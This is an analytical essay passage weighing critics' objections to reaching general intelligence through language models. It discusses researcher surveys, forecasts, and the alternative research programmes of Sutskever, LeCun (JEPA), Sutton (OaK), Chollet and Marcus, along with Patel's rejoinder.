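Many AI researchers had doubts similar to the critics' before the results of 2026. The usual evidence is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published in March 2025 with a report on the future of the field. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general intelligence. Fortune (2025) took this as support for LeCun, who had said a month earlier that merely scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI.

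### What the surveys asked

AAAI received answers from 475 people. About 67% worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other agents with bodies). AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* reports a share of 36% for the chapter on public perceptions. If the questions on AGI drew a similar share, the 76% represents between 110 and 200 people, who probably had a particular interest in AGI.

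The wording is a bigger problem. "Current AI approaches" might mean pretraining alone, everything companies were doing by early 2025, or machine learning in general, and "scaling up" excludes any new idea. "Unlikely" was the right answer both for someone who thinks AGI is impossible and for someone who expected language models to become generally intelligent after one more advance in reward training. The result supports the claim that scale alone won't be enough, but it is no evidence for the stronger claim that nothing built on a generative model can reach general intelligence, because AAAI didn't ask about that.

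Other answers bear more directly on the critics' reasons. About 62% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic, a result Marcus might welcome, although it is unclear what "half" means here. Three quarters of those who answered on embodiment considered it important for the future of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report also lists weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events and causal reasoning.

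The later paper *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger sample of 4,260 researchers, but the survey ran in June and July 2024 and asked mainly about benefits and harms. O’Donovan and colleagues also criticise surveys that ask researchers for predictions, arguing that these treat respondents as having privileged access to the future and hide how uncertain those respondents are.

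The most recent figures on AGI come from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute questions regularly. In April and May 2026, the institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and put the most likely date, if it happens, around 2050. That implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. These forecasts don't show which route the experts expect, because someone who expects AGI in 2050 may expect it to be a descendant of today's language models or something that replaces them.

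*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that answers like these also depend heavily on phrasing. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the survey asked about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the date was 2116.

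Experts have often underestimated progress too. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI's performance on three well-known benchmarks. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem such as the Riemann hypothesis by 2040. If the median expert had assigned the same chance to every year, that forecast would have implied less than a 10% chance of a solution by November 2026. The panel disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 81% or more and another quarter giving 30% or less. This record is a reason to discount experts' confidence about what current methods can't do, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about AGI.

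### Sutskever's call for new research

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubts scaling but does not reject the method. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview Patel published in November 2025, he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he divides the field's history into an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and another age of research from 2026. He expected models a hundred times larger to be better but not to transform what AI can do.

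Sutskever compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it. Another student practises for 100 hours, does well, and goes on to have the better career. Chollet's definition of intelligence distinguishes the two students in the same way. Sutskever told Patel that he had ideas about what was missing but could not discuss them freely, so nobody outside his company can judge his remedy.

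His forecast is hard to test because the leading companies changed their training methods while they scaled. The progress of 2026 could have come from more computation, from the kind of research he was calling for, or from both. If it came mostly from research, he was right about scaling, even though language models kept improving.

### LeCun's alternative: predicting descriptions

LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. His alternative to generative training is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It hides part of a picture or video and trains a network to predict a description of the hidden part instead of its pixels:

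L = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

Here x is the visible part and y the hidden part. The encoder E turns each into a list of numbers, and the predictor P estimates y's list from x's. Training also adjusts the encoder, so it can reduce the loss by leaving out whatever P can't predict, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

On its own, this objective has a trivial solution, which engineers call collapse. If the encoder returns the same list for every input, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, but the network has learned nothing. One remedy is to produce the second list with a slowly updated copy of the encoder that gradient descent doesn't train directly. Another is to penalise lists that vary too little from one input to the next.

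A deeper difficulty is that unpredictable details can matter. Nobody can predict a coin toss, but someone who has bet on it needs to notice the result. LeCun's general design allows for this by giving the predictor an extra variable that represents the possible outcomes. Whether training gets the right details into the description is an empirical question.

The best-known test so far is V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta released in June 2025, before LeCun left. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, from which it learned how the arm's actions change the scene. To move a cup, the system starts with a picture of the desired result. It generates several sequences of actions, predicts a description of where each would lead, and picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. It then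 carries out the first action and plans again. Meta reported that it succeeded in 65–80% of attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down in new places.

The robot needed only about three times as many hours as LeCun's teenage driver, but its task was far simpler and it had first watched a million hours of video, roughly ten times as long as a 17-year-old has been awake. Its errors also compound, because the system predicts several steps ahead by feeding each prediction into the next. Assran and colleagues list this build-up over long plans among the system's limitations. The system limits the build-up by observing the real scene after every action, much as a coding agent does by running its code after every change. LeCun's own system is therefore evidence that feedback, rather than a change of architecture, stops errors from accumulating.

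### Oak Lab, Silver and learning from experience

Sutton announced in July 2026 that he and Javed were starting Oak Lab. In the announcement, quoted by Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed a thorough reworking. The company's name comes from OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, a design that Sutton presented in 2025. An agent built this way would do the following, all at once and without ever stopping:

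1. It builds features from what it senses, such as whether a door is open.
2. For a feature that seems useful, it sets itself the problem of bringing that feature about without giving up too much reward.
3. It learns a way of behaving that solves the problem and a rule for when to stop. The pair is called an option.
4. It learns a model of each option, which predicts what the world will be like when the option ends and how much reward will come on the way.
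5. It plans with these models, so it can think about opening the door without thinking about each movement of its hand.

The agent then keeps the features that proved useful in planning and replaces others. Javed told Sequoia Capital that elite athletes do something similar when they invent names for very specific moves. No coach could have given them all of these names, because the right abstractions depend on the athlete's body and the sport.

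In the same interview, Sutton said the field had no instances of learning a model and then planning with it. That is wrong. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned its own model of Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, planned with it, and matched or beat AlphaZero. V-JEPA 2 also plans with a learned model. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the agent has discovered for itself. This is more defensible, although MuZero also learned its own internal representation of the board. But MuZero had no abstraction over time, since it planned one move after another.

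OaK is still a plan, and the results published so far cover parts of the design, chiefly continual backpropagation on small networks. Sutton's team published a 12-step version of it in 2022. He considers step two, continual deep learning, almost the most important because it makes the rest possible, and he hopes to have it working well within a couple of years. The long-term aim is a trillion-weight mind that runs on 20 watts, which Javed says is impossible with current hardware.

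David Silver, Sutton's former student, led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects at DeepMind and has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue a similar aim. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton proposed agents that learn from long streams of experience, with rewards measured in the world. For an agent that helps someone get fit, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. This would answer the complaint that rewards exist only in games and mathematics, but someone would still have to choose the measurements, and a high step count doesn't guarantee good health.

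One example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" also supports the paper's opponents, because the system learned from human examples first. According to the paper, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning, so most of its learning came from its own attempts.

### Chollet's program search and Marcus's hybrids

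Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the company Ndea in 2025 to combine neural networks with program search, in which a computer tries short programs until one reproduces all the given examples. With 50 operations to choose from at each step, there are 50⁸, or about 39 trillion, eight-step programs. If a trained network can narrow each step to the five most likely operations, the search has only 390,625 programs to try.

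A 2024 result shows that this idea is promising but can depend heavily on generative models. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This solved about half of the public evaluation puzzles, far more than language models solved at the time by answering directly. The search was crude, but it relied on a model that had learned by imitating human code.

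Marcus recommends hybrids of networks and symbolic systems, and often cites AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. A symbolic program deduces everything it can from a geometry problem. If that doesn't solve it, a language model adds a point or line, and the program tries again. The combination solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems, while the symbolic program alone solved 14. This is good evidence that each part helps the other, but weaker evidence that general intelligence needs built-in symbols, since two years later OpenAI's general-purpose model was finding proofs in ordinary mathematical language and only then translating them into Lean.

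### Whether gradient descent is at fault

The systems with results share one component of the standard method and differ in most of the others:

| System | Gradient descent | Imitates or reproduces its data | Human-made data | Weights fixed in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes | Only the results of its own search | No | Yes |
| V-JEPA 2 | Yes | No, it predicts descriptions | Yes, mostly internet video | Yes |
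| AlphaGeometry's language model | Yes | Yes | No, a program generated its examples | Yes |
| Walking robot with continual backpropagation | Yes, plus random new units | No | No | No |
| Program search with GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If any of these led to general intelligence, it would show that gradient descent can work, at least as one ingredient, and the fault would have to lie elsewhere. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that following gradients is slow because the network moves only in directions already known to help, but even his continual backpropagation relies on gradient descent to test its new units. To show that gradient descent itself is the problem, a critic would need a task on which it fails with every objective and every source of data, and another method that succeeds on that task.

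AlphaZero narrows the search for the fault further. Leaving out a term that keeps its weights small, the loss for one position is

L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

The first part compares the game's result z with the network's forecast v. In the second part, p(a) is the probability the network gives to move a, and π(a) is the share of its search that AlphaZero spent on that move. This second part is cross-entropy, the same measure of error that trains a language model, but here the targets come from the search, which usually chooses better than the network because it looks ahead. The network learns to match the search, and the next search starts from a better network, so AlphaZero's imitation isn't limited by human skill. The trouble Sutton sees in imitation must therefore lie in where the targets come from, not in the cross-entropy formula, and reward training on a language model's own successful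 attempts already changes where they come from.

### Remedies that other critics would reject

The critics agree that today's language models are not enough and disagree about nearly everything else. The last column of this table is an inference from their stated views:

| Objection | What it targets | Proposed remedy | Who would reject the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation can't discover (Sutton) | Generative objective, human data | Act, and learn from the results | LeCun: trial and error is too slow to be the main method |
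| No goals (Sutton) | Generative objective | A reward to maximise | LeCun: designers should write objectives for a planner |
| Compounding errors, wasted detail (LeCun) | Generative objective | JEPA with planning | Sutton: learning from recorded video is still mimicry |
| Solutions that fail elsewhere (Sutton) | Gradient descent | Random new units, a learning rate for every weight | Marcus: the network would still lack symbols |
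| No general rules (Marcus) | Network design | Built-in symbols and basic knowledge | Sutton: built-in knowledge loses in the long run |
| Retrieval in place of new skills (Chollet) | Pretraining without adaptation | Program search for each task | Sutton, if people choose the building blocks |
| No learning after release (Sutton, Javed) | Frozen weights | Update the weights during use | None of these critics |
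| Generalises worse than people (Sutskever) | The whole recipe | Unpublished research | Nobody can judge it yet |

Critics disagree most sharply about built-in knowledge. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that methods that can use more and more computation, such as search and learning, have always overtaken methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a problem. He told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a good and a bad example of this. They scaled enormously by absorbing the internet, but he said that the internet is finite, so their dependence on human knowledge will eventually hold them back. Marcus wants designers to build in more, including symbolic operations and basic ideas of objects, space and cause.

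Marcus and Sutton disagree less than they seem to. Marcus has pointed out that AlphaZero had a good deal built in, including the rules of the game and a procedure for searching through moves. Sutton can accept the search, since it works for any game and benefits from more computation, and OaK also has plenty of general machinery built in. Their main disagreement is about building in facts about the world. MuZero is evidence for Sutton's view, because it played no worse than AlphaZero without being given the rules. But Go is a small world in which a program can play millions of games, and AlphaGeometry shows that an exact set of rules is very useful when someone can supply it.

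Sutton and LeCun also disagree about reward. LeCun has compared learning to a cake in which learning by observation is the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. In the Harvard lecture he recommended using reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. His reason is that rewards carry very little information. If an agent passes a test half the time, each result carries one bit, even if the attempt took thousands of steps. If it passes 1% of the time, the average result carries only 0.08 bits. A second of video contains much more to learn from.

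Sutton's answer in OaK is that reward does not have to teach the agent everything. The agent learns its models from whatever it observes, and reward determines which features and options are worth having. So Sutton and LeCun both want an agent that learns a model of the world and plans with it, and they agree more than their slogans suggest. They still disagree about whether the agent can learn most of its model by watching, as LeCun thinks, or has to act. Sutton counts world models learned from video as generative mimicry. That seems too harsh for V-JEPA 2, which doesn't generate video and, in its last stage of training, learned the effects of a robot's actions from recordings. However, people were controlling the robots in those recordings.

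These conflicts arise partly because the critics have different examples of intelligence in mind, so a system might satisfy one of them but not the others. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* noticed that Patel was thinking of science and engineering while Sutton was thinking of infants. When Sequoia's interviewer objected that squirrels can't prove theorems, Sutton replied that they don't play chess either, and that such things are comparatively easy for computers. LeCun favours cats and four-year-olds as examples, and Chollet favours a person facing a new puzzle.

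### Which objections stand or fall together

The critics' objections make a weaker combined case if some depend on others. Suppose someone thinks each of four objections has a 50% chance of being fatal. The chance that at least one is fatal is 94% (1 − 0.5⁴) if they are independent, but only 50% if all four depend entirely on a single premise.

The objection about goals can hold without the one about frozen weights, and vice versa, although Sutton connects them by arguing that a system without goals gets no feedback and so cannot learn in use. An agent trained by reward to fix software has a goal and gets feedback from every test it runs, but it doesn't learn in use if its developers have frozen its weights. A language model that took a gradient step on every user reply would get feedback and learn in use, but it could still have no goal.

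The objection that models only imitate people is separate from the objection that they are brittle, and the two even conflict. A system that imitated people perfectly, in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones, would be exactly as brittle as people. It would get the kiwi problem right about as often as they do, and it would have to learn new subjects over the years as they do, which Byrnes thinks a frozen network can't. Such a system would count as generally intelligent under any definition that takes a person as the standard. The objection that a model can only match people is therefore a reason to doubt that imitation can exceed human ability, but not a reason to doubt that it can reach general intelligence.

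Brittleness is then the more serious charge because, if it is correct, real models imitate people poorly outside their training data. A critic can consistently argue both that models copy people where they have examples and that they fail where they have none. But the remedies differ, since using more reward and less human data would address the ceiling but would not obviously make a network generalise better. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, reward training made models more reliable at what they could already do but added little new ability.

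### Patel's reply and what counts as a route

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel conceded more than he had during the interview. He restated Sutton's case as a complaint about wasted computation, because companies use most of a language model's computation to run it, and it learns nothing while running. He agreed that language models lack continual learning and use data inefficiently, but he denied that imitation and learning from experience exclude each other.

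Patel's main evidence is AlphaGo, which learned from human games before it played against itself and became better than any human player. AlphaZero, which used no human games, was better still, so human data wasn't necessary for superhuman play but didn't prevent it. Patel also borrows Sutskever's comparison of internet text to fossil fuel. Fossil fuels will run out, he argues, but nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels, and burning coal didn't stop civilisation from moving to other sources of energy.

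This is a good reply to "dead end", and Oak Lab's founders have since come closer to it. Javed told Sequoia Capital that companies can do as much pretraining as they like, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton said that nature and nurture should be friends, and predicted that people will copy intelligent robots rather than have each one start from nothing. If a robot can start from a copy of another robot's knowledge, it isn't clear why it couldn't start from a language model's. The remaining objections are Sutton's worry that researchers grow attached to human knowledge and Javed's doubt that an existing model can be taught to learn continually.

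Patel ends by predicting that if language models reach AGI first, the successors they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. In that case, Sutton would be right about the successors but wrong on the main question, because generative training would already have led to general intelligence.

The case is harder if language models never become generally intelligent but are good enough at research to help build something that does. Suppose a team of language-model agents works out how to make OaK learn reliably, writes the code and starts it with random weights. None of the language models' knowledge passes into the new system. Sutton would be right about which kind of system is intelligent, but the companies that invested in language models would still have reached general intelligence through them. Calling this a "route" stretches the word, because compilers and graphics cards would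 have contributed in the same sense. One could instead ask how much longer the work would have taken without language models. They would be a convenience if they shortened it by a few months, but it would be odd to call them a dead end if they shortened it by thirty years.

In many intermediate cases, the new system inherits something. It might start from a language model's weights, learn from the model's explanations, or read what people have written. Javed wants agents to learn from human culture as part of their experience, so even Oak Lab's agent would draw on human text, though it would not be trained to reproduce it.

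Sutskever's view of the goal makes what pretraining supplies less important. In a passage quoted by Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, he says that a human being is not an AGI, because a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. He imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows very little and is eager to learn. Today's models are nearly the reverse, with vast knowledge and a weak ability to add to it. Generative pretraining has gone a good part of the way towards a system that already knows how to do every job. But if the aim is that 15-year-old, most of what pretraining supplies is knowledge the student could pick up later, and nobody has published a way to build the ability to learn that is still missing.
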